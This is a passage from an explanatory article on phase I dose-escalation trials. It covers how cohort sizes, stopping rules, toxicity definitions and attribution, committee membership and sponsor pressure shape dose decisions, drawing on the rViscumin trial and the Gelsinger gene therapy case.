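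To test whether irregular cohort sizes do harm, Park and colleagues simulated trials with five doses, up to 30 patients and a target DLT rate of 30%, drawing cohort sizes from the pattern in the real trials. The CRM and BOIN found the correct MTD about 60% of the time when every cohort had three patients. With irregular cohorts, their accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The share of patients treated above the MTD also fell, by 0.75 points under the CRM and 1.5 under BOIN. The results changed little when half of all cohorts were the wrong size, or when the simulated investigators enlarged or shrank a cohort in response to a DLT.

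These results are less reassuring than they sound, because 42 of the 45 real trials used the 3+3 design or a variant of it. Park and colleagues could not simulate irregular cohorts under the 3+3 design, which has no rule for most of them. In those trials, the investigators presumably had to improvise. (Two of the four researchers, Suyu Liu and Ying Yuan, invented BOIN, and they present its tolerance of irregular cohorts as a reason to replace the 3+3 design.)

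Cohort size matters if a team improvises by counting two patients without a DLT as a full cohort of three. At a dose with a 40% risk of DLT, the chance that nobody has one is 22% with three patients but 36% with two. A sponsor in a hurry to escalate would therefore benefit twice from not replacing a dropout, because the trial saves a month and a toxic dose is more likely to pass.

Changing the cohort size is a milder breach than failing to stop. The next dose still depends on how patients fared, although on more or less evidence than planned, and two dose-limiting toxicities would bring the dose down. If a committee escalates after the stopping rule is met, the next patients get a higher dose despite results that should have prevented it. The simulations don't measure that risk, because the simulated committees always followed the design's recommendation.

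### Stopping criteria that committees missed

Committees can also break a rule while believing that they are following it. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) approves and inspects trials. In its *Dose Escalation* (2018), an MHRA inspector described what she and her colleagues had found.

A safety review committee usually works from listings that the sponsor or a contractor compiles from each site's records. Inspectors found that staff had left out adverse events, including serious ones, that were in the original records. Other events had no severity or attribution, and some listings lacked important blood results, heart tracings or drug levels that the protocol told the committee to review. Under one written procedure, interim reviews would use "dirty" data, meaning data that nobody had finished checking, but the regulator and ethics committee that approved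 the trial had not seen that procedure.

Some trials had therefore met a stopping criterion in their approved protocol and escalated anyway, and others had seriously risked doing so. MHRA gives no numbers, so the findings show that this happens but not how often.

If the hospital in the imaginary antibody trial had not yet entered the abnormal liver result at 3 mg/kg when the committee met, the committee would have seen no DLTs in that cohort and raised the dose to 5 mg/kg, following the 3+3 design exactly. The plain CRM would have done the same. Overdose control would have held the dose, but it could not have detected the missing result. A doctor who had seen the patient could have spoken up, but only if she was at the meeting.

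Healthy-volunteer trials traditionally ran in a single unit, where the principal investigator knew every participant and controlled all the data. In a trial spread over several hospitals, only the sponsor or its contractor sees everything. Monitors used to check paper forms against medical records before collecting them, but with electronic records, sponsors can use entries that nobody has checked. Busy sites fall behind with data entry, and outside laboratories may not know that a dosing decision depends on their results.

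A sponsor under time pressure can simply hold the meeting before the checks are finished. The missing data will usually make the drug look safer, because unrecorded adverse events aren't counted.

Unless the protocol says otherwise, MHRA expects a committee to review all the data from everyone in the cohort. Someone must have checked the data, especially those relevant to the stopping criteria, and the written decision must reach the clinical and pharmacy teams before the next dosing. MHRA can accept lighter checks for patients who have run out of treatment options and can't wait, but the protocol must say so. It also warns investigators that they could be prosecuted if a decision based on inaccurate data harms a participant and they took no steps to verify the data.

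### Changing the rule lawfully

A sponsor that finds a rule inconvenient can often avoid breaking it, most openly by making a substantial amendment (now called a "substantial modification" in the EU). *Designing integrated early-phase protocols to reduce substantial modifications* (Schultz-Heienbrok, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) sets out when European rules require one. It records a consensus among German regulators, ethics committee members, companies and research units on trials outside oncology. Changes that need a substantial amendment include new stopping rules and new criteria for who may join.

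Once regulators and the ethics committee approve an amendment, a trial that follows the new rule is compliant, even if the old rule would have required it to stop.

Sponsors would like fewer amendments, and Schultz-Heienbrok and colleagues describe how to avoid them by writing options into the protocol from the start. These can include optional cohorts, larger cohorts, extra blood samples, or a move from single to repeated doses. For each option, the protocol must state the conditions, the minimum data and who decides, and no decision may override the principal investigator. This keeps the main benefit of precommitment but makes protocols longer, and Schultz-Heienbrok and colleagues warn that very long protocols are hard to read and lead to mistakes.

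Intermediate doses, such as 4 mg/kg in the antibody trial, also need no amendment if the protocol lists them. Testing one is often sensible because the best dose may lie between two planned ones, but each added dose is another chance for a toxic dose to be judged safe by chance.

Deciding who is evaluable attracts less attention. Protocols commonly count a patient only if she has had a DLT or has taken enough of the drug for her result to be informative. Suppose a protocol requires 21 days of treatment, and a patient stops on day 10 because of constant nausea that doesn't qualify as a DLT. She isn't counted, even though the drug may be why she stopped. Schultz-Heienbrok and colleagues want the protocol to justify any decision based on incomplete data, and MHRA advises sponsors to check that their wording on replacing withdrawn participants doesn't accidentally shrink the cohort. Changing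 the definition of evaluable during a trial would change when the stopping rule applies, and so should require an amendment, but no one needs permission to interpret a vague definition generously.

An abnormal blood result may be a laboratory error, so a protocol can require a second sample before the result counts. It must set the cut-off and the rules for retesting beforehand, or a site could keep testing until it got a normal value. Restart clauses also depend on conditions already in the protocol.

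### What outsiders can see

Checking whether a trial followed its rule requires the rule, any amendments, and the results in the order they arrived. Published trials seldom provide all three. Ursino, Villacampa and colleagues, in *SPIRIT-DEFINE explanation and elaboration*, cite a review of early-phase protocols in which fewer than 40% defined which patients' results would count in escalation decisions, and fewer than 40% included dose transition pathways. An outsider could not have used most of these protocols to check which patients should have been counted.

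The SPIRIT-DEFINE checklist is meant to improve this. Yap, Rekowski and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing quality and impact of early phase dose-finding clinical trial protocols*, created it by adding 17 items to an existing checklist for trial protocols and modifying 15 others. A protocol should give the criteria for raising or lowering the dose and for stopping early, along with the timing of each review and the information it will use. If the sponsor has not fixed these in advance, the protocol should explain why. It should also state whether the cohort size is fixed or flexible and whether the trial may skip doses. The checklist retains an item on the sponsor's role in design, analysis and the decision to publish.

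A companion checklist, CONSORT-DEFINE, covers published results. It extends the general CONSORT checklist, which already includes reporting important changes made after a trial began and the reasons for them. If researchers had followed that standard, they would have explained the move to 1,400 mg/m² in the quercetin trial and the irregular cohorts in the 35 other trials. However, both checklists are recommendations, and neither can reveal a toxicity that the site failed to report.

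Incomplete reporting makes even the simplest figures uncertain. Of the 102 trials that Park and colleagues reviewed, 57 published only the total number of patients at each dose. The share of the 102 that kept to their planned cohort sizes could therefore be anywhere from 10%, if none of those 57 did, to 66%, if all of them did. Counting how often trials ignored their stopping rules is even harder, because a total such as two DLTs among nine patients doesn't show whether the second DLT came before or after the decision to escalate. Some trials may have no public record at all, since researchers don't have to register phase I trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the main American registry.

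Inspectors can see more than journal readers, who see only the adverse events that reached the committee. The MHRA expects each trial's master file, the archive kept by the sponsor and the investigators, to hold the data the committee saw, proof that someone had checked them, the minutes and the decision. With that file and the patients' original records, an inspector can reconstruct an escalation and find adverse events that never reached the committee.

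## Who decides what counts as a toxicity

Inspectors can use a trial's records to check whether the committee followed its rule, but the rule relies on a count of dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs). That count depends on the protocol's definition of a DLT, its observation window and doctors' judgments about what caused each event. The sponsor sets the definition and window before anyone has taken the drug. Doctors judge the cause during the trial, when they often know how another DLT would affect the next dose.

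### Definitions and exclusions

*Redefining Dose-Limiting Toxicity* (Postel-Vinay, 2015) gives the traditional definition of a dose-limiting toxicity in cancer trials as any reaction of grade 3 or higher in the first treatment cycle, except hair loss and a grade 3 fall in neutrophils (white blood cells that fight infection) without fever. Protocol writers usually start from this definition and adapt it to their drug.

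Their changes can determine whether a patient counts as having a toxicity. Suppose a woman could join either of two real trials. *Phase I/II study of cisplatin combined with weekly paclitaxel in patients with* advanced lung cancer combined two chemotherapy drugs. The other trial tested rViscumin in patients with solid tumours. Late in her first cycle, after her last infusion, her neutrophils fall to grade 4 but recover within two days, and she has no fever. In the same week, she has grade 3 vomiting that medicine does not control.

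A patient might have a grade 4 fall in neutrophils that lasts less than four days, and vomiting that doctors cannot control rapidly. In the rViscumin trial, either reaction would count as a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT), because the protocol counted every grade 4 blood result and excluded vomiting only if doctors could control it rapidly. Neither would count in the chemotherapy trial, because its protocol required a grade 4 fall in neutrophils to last at least four days despite treatment to raise them, and excluded vomiting altogether.

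| Reaction in the first cycle | DLT in the chemotherapy trial? | DLT in the rViscumin trial? |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 4 fall in neutrophils for two days, no fever | No | Yes |
| Grade 3 vomiting that medicines fail to control | No | Yes |
| Grade 3 fatigue | Yes | Yes |
| Grade 2 diarrhoea that makes the patient miss her day 8 infusion | Yes | No |

The pazopanib trial excluded fatigue, which both of these trials would have counted. If one other patient in the woman's cohort of three had a DLT, a 3+3 trial using the rViscumin definition would lower the dose, while a 3+3 trial using the chemotherapy definition would treat three more patients at the same dose. The chemotherapy trial itself used a more lenient rule than the 3+3. It added three patients even after two DLTs among the first three patients, and it accepted a dose at which up to a third of patients had a DLT.

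Both definitions are reasonable for their drugs. Doctors expect chemotherapy to lower neutrophils for a few days and know how to manage it, whereas nobody had much experience with rViscumin. But animal studies or similar drugs often give a sponsor a good idea of which reactions to expect, and therefore which exclusions would help it most.

A definition can also be too narrow because it was developed for older treatments. Postel-Vinay points out that the traditional definition comes from chemotherapy, which patients take for a limited period, and is poorly suited to long-term treatment with newer targeted drugs. Some protocols therefore count prolonged grade 2 reactions, or irreversible ones affecting the nerves, eyes or heart, but this was still rare in 2015. She describes a survey in which 65 experienced investigators disagreed about which milder reactions to include.

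### The observation window

Most cancer protocols count only DLTs in the first cycle, typically three or four weeks. Postel-Vinay and her colleagues looked at 445 patients in 36 trials of targeted drugs and found that more than half of the severe toxicities came after the first cycle. In a second study, of 54 trials, 15 to 20% of patients received less than three quarters of the intended amount of drug because doctors had reduced or interrupted their treatment. Fatigue appeared mainly in later cycles.

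A smaller study, *Delayed adverse events in phase I trials of molecularly targeted and cytotoxic agents* (Welsh, Spicer and Sarker, 2018), counted DLTs themselves in the records of 127 patients in 15 trials at one London hospital. Seventeen events met the criteria for a DLT, ten in the first cycle and seven in cycles two to six. The rules for the next dose would therefore have missed the seven later events, or 41% of the total.

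The risk per cycle was lower after the first cycle. Of the 420 cycles the patients completed, the 127 first cycles had ten DLTs (8%) and the 293 later ones had seven (2%). If a trial can monitor only one cycle, the first is the best choice, but the risk adds up over months of treatment. If the hospital's ratio of total to first-cycle DLTs (17 to 10) held elsewhere, a dose with a 20% risk of a DLT in the first cycle would have a risk of about 34% over six cycles, which many trial designers would not knowingly accept.

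Waiting six cycles before each dose increase would make a trial last years instead of months. The European research group to which Postel-Vinay belonged recommended that each decision still be made after the first cycle, but that reviewers also consider later DLTs in patients on lower doses, along with any reaction that led doctors to interrupt treatment or reduce the dose. Four in five surveyed investigators wanted a longer window, provided it didn't delay recruitment. A commentary in Cancer World (2017) is more sceptical of what early trials can achieve, and favours choosing the best dose in a later trial that randomly assigns patients to different doses.

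Either approach leaves some discretion to the committee. If the protocol requires reviewers to "consider" a late reaction, they still have to decide whether to hold the dose because of it.

### The rViscumin trial

*Using the continual reassessment method* (Paoletti, Baron and colleagues, 2006) describes a European trial in which reclassifying one event affected the next dose. Wheeler and colleagues retell it in detail. The drug was rViscumin, a lectin (a protein that binds to sugars), and the target was a 20% risk of a DLT. The trial began at 10 ng/kg, 1% of the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) in dogs, and gave each new patient a higher dose until one had a DLT. It then used the continual reassessment method (CRM) to choose doses.

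The first ten patients reached 3,200 ng/kg without even a moderate reaction. Patient 11, at 4,000, had grade 3 asthenia, or severe weakness, which counted as a DLT. The model estimated an 18% risk at 3,200, and patient 12 received that dose. The dose then rose again until patient 26, at 4,800, had a grade 3 rise in liver enzymes.

At that point the safety review committee met to choose the dose for patient 27. It recoded patient 11's asthenia as not dose-limiting because it had resolved the same day. With that DLT removed, the model estimated a 21% risk at 5,600 ng/kg, almost exactly on target. The committee also considered the type of reaction patient 26 had had, and gave patient 27 the higher dose of 5,600 ng/kg.

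The trial ended after 37 patients. Patients 26, 35 and 37 had DLTs, all grade 3 rises in liver enzymes. Patients 35 and 37 were treated at 6,400. None of the patients treated at 5,600 had a DLT. The committee declared 5,600 the MTD, with an estimated risk of 16% and a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 44%.

There is a good case for the recoding. Asthenia (weakness) that passes within a day is a poor reason to deny later patients a higher dose, and no other patient in the trial had asthenia severe enough to count. The protocol already excluded nausea, vomiting and fever that doctors could control quickly, and the committee applied the same idea to asthenia.

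But the protocol's list of exclusions did not include asthenia, and the committee recoded patient 11's asthenia only after a second DLT had made a dose increase harder to justify. The patient had recovered the same day, so the grounds for recoding had existed since then, yet the event still counted as a DLT while 15 more patients took the drug. The later results can't show whether the decision was right, because a dose with a true risk of 30% could easily have produced the same data.

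Reclassifying a single event can change the dose a model recommends. In the imaginary antibody trial, the target DLT risk was 25%. After one DLT among nine patients, the CRM estimated the risk at 18% for 3 mg/kg and 38% for 5 mg/kg, and recommended staying at 3 mg/kg. If the committee decided that this event was not a DLT, the estimates would drop to 10% and 28%, and the model would recommend 5 mg/kg. The committee would then be following the model exactly in choosing the dose that caused DLTs in two of three patients.

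Recoding is plainly right in some cases, such as when a scan shows that a tumour in the liver caused the enzymes to rise, or a repeat test reveals a laboratory error. New evidence can also lead staff to recode an event as a DLT. Hather and Mackey (2008), in *Some notable properties of the standard oncology phase I design*, write that trial staff often recognise a DLT only after several other patients have had the same problem. By then the trial may have moved to higher doses that the rule would have forbidden if staff had recognised the first case in time. A ban on recoding would therefore keep some errors that made the drug look safer than it was.

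### How reliable attribution is

Attributing a symptom to the new drug is difficult in cancer patients because the disease and other medicines can cause the same symptoms. Advanced cancer makes people tired, and tumours that spread to the liver raise liver enzyme levels. Doctors usually rate an event's link to the drug as unrelated, unlikely, possible, probable or definite. Hather and Mackey describe a cautious convention under which any listed event counts as a DLT unless doctors can rule out the drug as the cause.

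Placebo groups can test how reliably doctors attribute symptoms to a drug, because a drug that a patient never took can't have caused her symptoms. *Evaluation of the value of attribution in the interpretation of adverse event data* (Hillman, Mandrekar and colleagues, 2010) examined 7,736 adverse events in 398 cancer patients who received placebos in two randomised trials. Doctors, who did not know which patients had received the drug, classed 47% of the events in one trial and 50% in the other as at least possibly related to it. When a patient had the same event at several visits, the attribution changed at least once in 36% of cases in one trial and 31% in the other.

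Some of those changes may have been sensible responses to new information. But attribution also depended partly on the patient's sex in one trial and on how well the patient could manage daily activities in the other, and neither should matter much for a placebo.

Doctors in other trials have been much less ready to blame the drug. In *Effect of minocycline on changes in affective behaviors, cognitive function, and inflammation*, a placebo-controlled trial in women having chemotherapy for breast cancer, they judged 83% of 698 adverse events unrelated or unlikely to be related to the drug, perhaps because chemotherapy was another obvious possible cause. They judged three grade 3 events possibly or probably related, but two of these, including the only "probable" one, occurred in women taking the placebo.

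The placebo studies can only detect one kind of mistake, blaming the drug for something it didn't cause. In a dose-escalation trial, this mistake keeps the dose lower. A sponsor in a hurry would benefit from the opposite mistake, where doctors attribute a real drug reaction to the cancer or another medicine.

Eaton, Iasonos and colleagues (2016), in *Toxicity attribution in phase I trials*, looked for drug reactions that doctors had wrongly recorded as "unrelated" to the drug. They used the records of 1,156 patients from 38 early cancer trials, who had 11,909 toxicities in total. Drug reactions become more common as the dose rises, while symptoms of the cancer should not. If doctors often recorded drug reactions as "unrelated", events in that category would also become more common at higher doses. Those events showed no statistically significant increase with dose, while events that doctors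 had attributed to the drug increased clearly. Even events rated only "possible" increased, which suggests that doctors who chose that rating were often right to suspect the drug.

This is the best evidence that doctors in early trials don't routinely explain away toxicity, but it has gaps. For severe events, which matter for DLTs, the p-value was 0.09, so a modest amount of misclassification could have gone undetected. Doctors also know which dose a patient is taking. If they blame the drug more readily at high doses, they would label fewer ordinary symptoms "unrelated" at those doses, which could mask drug reactions they had wrongly labeled that way. A pooled analysis of nearly 12,000 events also would not reveal a few disputed cases when each trial decided whether to escalate.

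### What attribution errors do to a trial

Zohar and O'Quigley (2009), in *Sensitivity study of dose-finding methods*, give a formula for the effect of both mistakes. If R is the true risk of a DLT, a is the share of true DLTs that doctors miss, and b is the share of other patients whom they wrongly record as having one, then

recorded risk = (1 − a) × R + b × (1 − R)

If doctors call a quarter of true DLTs unrelated to the drug and make no other mistakes, a dose with a true DLT risk of 40% has a recorded risk of 30% (0.75 × 40%). Under the 3+3 design, its chance of passing rises from 31% to 49%.

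| True risk of a DLT | Recorded risk if doctors miss a quarter | Chance of passing 3+3 with no errors | Chance of passing if doctors miss a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 71% | 81% |
| 30% | 22.5% | 49% | 65% |
| 40% | 30% | 31% | 49% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 17% | 35% |

A dose with a true toxicity risk of 50% becomes twice as likely to pass. Model-based designs have the same problem. With a target of 30%, a model would tend to select the dose whose true risk is 40%, and treating more patients would only narrow the uncertainty around the mistaken estimate of 30%.

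Recording a false dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) usually distorts the results more than missing a real one, because most patients don't have a DLT. If the true risk at a dose is 10%, missing one in ten DLTs lowers the recorded risk to 9%, while wrongly recording a DLT in one in ten of the other patients raises it to 19%.

Zohar and O'Quigley found the same pattern when they simulated trials with 36 patients and six doses, using 200 different relationships between dose and toxicity. False DLTs influenced the recommended dose more than missed ones did, and the designs still worked well unless too many DLTs were missed. But they add that missed DLTs expose patients in the trial to higher doses than they would otherwise have received. This can harm them even if the trial recommends a sensible dose.

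Iasonos, Gounder and colleagues (2012) compared the 3+3 design with the CRM in simulated trials in *The impact of non-drug-related toxicities on the estimation of the maximum tolerated*. The CRM was on average 35% more accurate at finding the MTD when the simulated doctors made no errors, and it remained more accurate when they did. When the doctors wrongly blamed the drug for 15% of toxicities that had other causes, the CRM recommended a dose within two levels of the MTD 68% of the time, compared with 17% for the 3+3 design.

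The 3+3 design chose a wrong dose in about three quarters of the simulated trials. It was more accurate when doctors attributed 30% of true dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs) to other causes, probably because the design often stops below the intended dose and missing some DLTs offsets this. Trials can't rely on this correction, since nobody can arrange for doctors to miss the right number of DLTs.

Wrong labels have less effect on the CRM because it uses every patient's result, which reduces the weight of any one label. O'Quigley, who invented the method, worked on both of these studies, but the explanation is sound for mistakes that occur at random.

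A committee under pressure looks hardest for another explanation when a single DLT is preventing escalation, so its errors are not random. Suppose a committee running a 3+3 trial explains away one DLT at each dose whenever it needs to. It would escalate with one DLT among the first three patients. With two, it would treat three more patients and escalate if none of those three had a DLT. At a true DLT risk of 40%, the chance of escalating would be 71%, compared with 49% if the committee missed a quarter of DLTs at random.

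### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to count every severe event whatever its cause. Hillman and colleagues' results support this for large randomised trials, where the placebo group shows how many events would have happened anyway. Most cancer dose-escalation trials have no such group, and their patients are very ill. If 20% of patients had a severe event in the first cycle because of their cancer, a harmless drug would have a 71% chance of passing each dose level in a 3+3 trial, and only an 18% chance of passing five in a row.

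Investigators could allow for this by raising the trial's target above the background rate, but they would need to know that rate for their own mix of patients. Counting every event works better in healthy volunteers, who rarely have severe events unrelated to the drug. In cancer trials, a reasonable compromise is to count every event on the protocol's list unless a doctor can document another cause.

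Someone other than the treating doctor or the sponsor could also make the judgment. This is called adjudication, and it is established in late-phase trials. Russell, Blackwell and colleagues (2010) describe a committee of independent specialists who reviewed the heart failure cases in two large breast cancer trials of trastuzumab, so that both would use the same standard. Adjudication is rare elsewhere. *Identification, collection, and reporting of harms among non-industry-sponsored randomized clinical trials*, a study of drug trials in critically ill patients, obtained 30 protocols. Only 16 gave any guidance on how to attribute harms. Most of that guidance told investigators to use their best judgment, and one trial had an independent board.

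Adjudicators normally work without knowing which treatment a patient received. That is impossible in a dose-escalation trial where everybody gets the drug, but adjudicators could still work without knowing the dose, the number of earlier DLTs or the next planned dose. They should also rule on each event soon after it happens. In the rViscumin trial, that would have meant deciding about patient 11's weakness long before patient 26 fell ill.

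Adjudication takes time, and a cohort may have to wait while specialists request a scan or a second blood test. Adjudicators can't correct for events that the site never recorded, and their independence depends heavily on who appoints them. They may be no more accurate than the treating doctor, who has examined the patient, but they have less reason to want a particular answer.

Another approach is to write the attribution rules in advance. Wages, Horton and colleagues (2025) describe EMBOLDEN, a lymphoma trial in which one part raises the doses of pralatrexate and decitabine together. The protocol attributes severe mouth sores or a low platelet count to pralatrexate, and a low neutrophil count, with or without low platelets, to decitabine. The next patient receives either the same combination or one with less of the drug held responsible. If the reactions point to both drugs or fit neither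 pattern, the protocol leaves the cause open.

Such rules prevent anyone from deciding after the event which drug caused a toxicity, but they require earlier experience with both drugs, which a first-in-human trial lacks. They also address only which of two drugs is responsible, whereas the usual dispute is whether the drug or the disease is. Timing can help distinguish between the two drugs. Wages and colleagues mention a design in which patients start the second drug later in the cycle, so any DLT before then must come from the first.

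Some statisticians would let doctors report the probability that an event was a DLT instead of answering yes or no. If a doctor reported 60%, the model would give the event partial weight. In the antibody trial, the estimated risk at 5 mg/kg would then fall between 28%, the estimate if the DLT is excluded, and 38%, the estimate if it is counted. This would record what the doctor knows more accurately, but it could also make pressure harder to detect, because a doctor who lowers her estimate from 60% to 40% has not visibly reversed a decision.

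Smaller improvements would help under any design. *Improving attribution of adverse events in oncology clinical trials* (2019) recommends replacing the five categories with two or three, keeping fuller records of patients' health before treatment, training doctors in attribution and sharing adverse event reports faster during the trial. Eaton and colleagues also favour two categories, with "possible" counting as related. Fuller records would show whether a patient's fatigue or abnormal liver result began before treatment, and faster reports would let a doctor with one unexplained case learn that another hospital has just had a similar one.

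## Which approach resists sponsor pressure better

After doctors decide which reactions count as dose-limiting, a safety review committee made up mostly of sponsor staff and investigators decides whether the next cohort gets a higher dose. How well any method resists sponsor pressure therefore depends partly on who sits on the committee and who can refuse to follow its decision.

### Who decides and who can refuse

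The European guideline, which regulators revised after the 2016 death in Rennes, leaves the committee's membership largely to the sponsor. EMA wants the protocol to document the committee's members, their roles, their relationships to the sponsor and what the committee may decide. It also asks sponsors to consider including independent experts who are "(at least) external to the study". This requirement is weak because a sponsor can consider the idea and reject it, and a doctor who works for the same company on another drug might meet the literal minimum.

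Before the trial moves on, the committee must document its conclusions and evidence that someone checked the data. But EMA's list of what to document doesn't include votes or dissenting opinions, so the record may not show whether a decision was unanimous or narrow.

An independent data monitoring committee, whose members have less to lose if the trial stops, normally only advises the sponsor. In late-phase trials, keeping the interim comparison from the sponsor helps protect the committee's independence. Most cancer dose-escalation trials have no such comparison to withhold, because every patient gets the drug, so the committee's independence has to come from its members.

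Under good clinical practice, an investigator can refuse to give a dose or suspend the trial at her site even if the sponsor and the committee want to continue. In an emergency, EMA also lets her find out, without involving the sponsor, which treatment a participant received.

Ethicists disagree about how much investigators owe their patients, as Resnik explains in *The clinical investigator-subject relationship* (2009). Some believe that a doctor who runs a trial still owes each patient the best available care, even when the protocol requires something else. Others think that research has different goals from treatment, and that patients can agree to receive less than the best care. Resnik rejects the most radical version of the second view and holds that investigators must still protect participants from harm. That duty is enough to justify refusing a dangerous dose.

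Her refusal doesn't stop the sponsor from continuing at other hospitals or choosing a more willing investigator for its next trial.

### The Gelsinger case

A gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania shows what can happen to a strict written stopping rule when the person who must follow it has an interest in continuing the trial. The trial enrolled adults with a partial deficiency of ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC), an enzyme the liver needs to clear ammonia from the body. Doctors infused a disabled cold virus carrying a working copy of the OTC gene into the artery that supplies the liver. *Lessons learned from the gene therapy trial for ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency* (Wilson, 2009) describes six cohorts, each receiving roughly three times the dose of the one before. James Wilson directed the university's gene therapy institute and was the trial's sponsor.

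Jesse Gelsinger, who was 18 and had a mild form of the disease, was the last of 18 participants and the second to receive the highest dose. He received it on September 13, 1999, and died four days later after a massive immune reaction to the virus.

The FDA's *Notice of Opportunity for Hearing* (2002) sets out the protocol's stopping rule, which was much stricter than the 3+3 design. If two patients had grade 2 toxicity, the trial would pause until the team, the ethics committees of two hospitals and the FDA had all accepted an explanation. A single case of grade 3 toxicity would also halt it.

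In the fourth cohort, all four patients had grade 3 toxicity. According to an FDA official quoted in The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn researchers admit lapses in gene study* (1999), the team contacted the agency after the first two but did not report the next two until it sent their data two months later, and it moved up to the next dose without consulting the agency. In its *Notice of Initiation of Disqualification Proceeding and Opportunity to Explain* (2000), the FDA acknowledges that it had let the team enrol another patient after each toxicity they discussed. But the team had promised participants in the consent form that it would discuss each group's results with the FDA before raising the dose, and it did not do so before the fifth cohort.

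The 2000 notice lists five patients whose unexplained grade 3 toxicities should have stopped the trial. The 2002 notice bases that charge on only two of them. Both had raised liver enzymes, which the protocol named as a reason to stop.

The team had also revised the section containing the stopping rule, in July and November 1998, without sending the new versions to the FDA, so the agency held the team to the old rule. The first revision came within weeks of a patient's grade 3 rise in liver enzymes on June 25. A careful team might also revise a rule after an unexpected result, so the timing doesn't prove a bad motive. But the sponsor shouldn't be the only one to judge whether such a revision is justified.

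The university's ethics committee had little chance to intervene. In August 1999, a month before Gelsinger's infusion, Wilson told the committee in his annual report that "all participants have remained well". By the FDA's count, six patients had experienced grade 3 toxicities since the previous year's report. The new report also listed one patient's liver reaction and another's fever as grade 2 when both were grade 3.

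#### The financial interests

Wilson helped found Genovo, which held the rights to market his gene therapy discoveries. By 1999 it was giving his institute more than $4 million a year, according to Steinbrook in *The Gelsinger Case*. Wilson and his family had a 30% stake and the university had 3.2%. When another company agreed to buy Genovo in 2000, Wilson was due to receive shares then worth about $13.5 million, but their price later collapsed. *The Death of Jesse Gelsinger* (Robin Fretwell Wilson, 2010) reports that internal university documents had implicitly valued his stake at $28.5 to $33 million when the university approved the arrangement.

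A university committee had reviewed the conflict in 1995 and recommended, among other limits, that Wilson's shares carry no votes and that he stay off the company's scientific advisory board. The team also kept him away from the participants. But he remained the sponsor, so he was still responsible for deciding whether to stop the trial.

#### The settlement and the investigators' reply

In February 2005 the US government settled with three investigators, Wilson, Mark Batshaw and Steven Raper, and with their institutions. The University of Pennsylvania Almanac's *U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen’s Death* (2005) reproduces the announcement. The government alleged that toxicities in earlier patients should have ended the trial, and that the researchers had misrepresented the results to the authorities. The university paid $517,496 and Children's National Medical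 Center in Washington paid $514,622. Wilson agreed not to sponsor any FDA-regulated trial for five years, and Batshaw and Raper accepted three years of supervised clinical research. None admitted the allegations, and all maintained that they had acted lawfully.

In *Institute for Human Gene Therapy Responds to FDA* (University of Pennsylvania Almanac, 2000), Wilson's institute accepted that it should have sent the FDA the data on two patients in October and November 1998, instead of January 1999, and discussed them with the agency before continuing. It also pointed out that the FDA had had the data for more than six months when it approved the sixth cohort.

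Ten years after the death, Wilson said in Scientific American's *Gene therapy* (2009) that the team had continued because the liver reactions were "the kind of toxicity we would have expected" from animal studies and seemed manageable. In his own article that year, he accepted that some of the government's allegations had merit and called the non-compliance inexcusable. He described an overstretched team in which each research nurse oversaw as many as three trials, and a protocol with up to 54 changes in one revision. He concluded that investigators must follow a protocol "strictly and literally".

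James Wilson at first rejected the allegation of a financial conflict, arguing that Genovo wasn't the trial's sponsor and that the disease was too rare to attract much commercial interest. He later accepted that success could have raised Genovo's value and that he couldn't rule out an influence on his decisions. Robin Fretwell Wilson notes that a conflict of interest doesn't prove that anyone's judgment was affected, and that such proof will probably never exist unless the researcher confesses.

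#### How well the rule worked

The rule did not stop the trial, but it brought in the FDA after the first two toxicities in the fourth cohort. It also made later departures from the rule easy to prove, because an inspector only had to compare the laboratory results with the protocol's table of grades. If the protocol had only required the team to weigh any toxicity before continuing, the FDA could still have criticised the late reports, but it would have struggled to show that the trial should have stopped.

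Following the rule might not have saved Gelsinger. The FDA and ethics committees might have accepted an explanation from the team for the liver reactions and let the trial resume. None of the first 17 participants had a life-threatening reaction, and Gelsinger's reaction differed in kind from theirs. The FDA's approval of the sixth cohort also suggests that even a regulator with the data might not have ended the trial.

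This is only one case, and it became well known because a participant died. Trials in which a sponsor obeys an expensive stopping rule don't attract investigations, so we can't tell from this case how often such rules work.

### How much control sponsors have

Commercial sponsors can often influence a trial at several points. In *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials*, Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche (2012) examined the protocols and publications of 69 industry-sponsored randomised trials that appeared in *The Lancet* in 2008 and 2009. The sponsor seemed to have written 68 of the 69 protocols. The sponsor or its contractor entered the data without the academic authors in 52 trials, and the academic authors entered the data independently in only one.

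In 40 trials (58%), the sponsor could see the results as they accumulated. The protocols for 24 of these also let the sponsor stop the trial early for a broad range of reasons or without any constraint. Five more let the sponsor stop the trial early but didn't specify criteria, and the other 11 didn't state whether the sponsor could do so.

Lundh and colleagues looked separately at 12 company-funded trials that academics seemed to run, and found signs of sponsor influence in eight. In one of these, nobody could stop the trial without first consulting the sponsor.

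The study doesn't report which phases the trials belonged to. Randomised trials in a leading general medical journal are mostly later and larger than dose-escalation trials, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to phase I. Sponsors may have even more control in phase I trials, since their staff help decide each dose, but the study provides no evidence of this. It also measured what sponsors were able to do, not whether they abused their position.

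Neither this study nor the simulations and reviews of early trials compared fixed rules with human judgment under sponsor pressure in phase I. A comparison therefore has to rest mainly on reasoning about what a sponsor would need to do to get the decision it wants.

### What a sponsor would have to influence

Suppose a sponsor wants a higher dose than the evidence supports. The table shows where it could apply pressure under each approach.

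| Approach | Before the trial | During the trial | Who could notice | Trace left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed count | The definition of a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT), the observation window and the dose steps | How staff record or attribute one or two events | Anyone with the protocol and the patients' records | A dose that doesn't match the count, or an altered classification |
| Statistical model | All of these, plus the target, starting guesses and safety limits | The same events, or the model's settings | A statistician with the approved program | A recommendation that nobody can reproduce, or an altered classification |
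| Free judgment | Who sits on the committee | What the members think or are willing to say | Mostly the people at the meeting | Minutes that give a plausible reason |
| Caution-only override | The underlying rule, and who may override it | The count or model, and the willingness of doctors to object | As for the underlying rule, but few people would notice a suppressed objection | As for the underlying rule, but none if a doctor stays silent |

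#### Fixed counts

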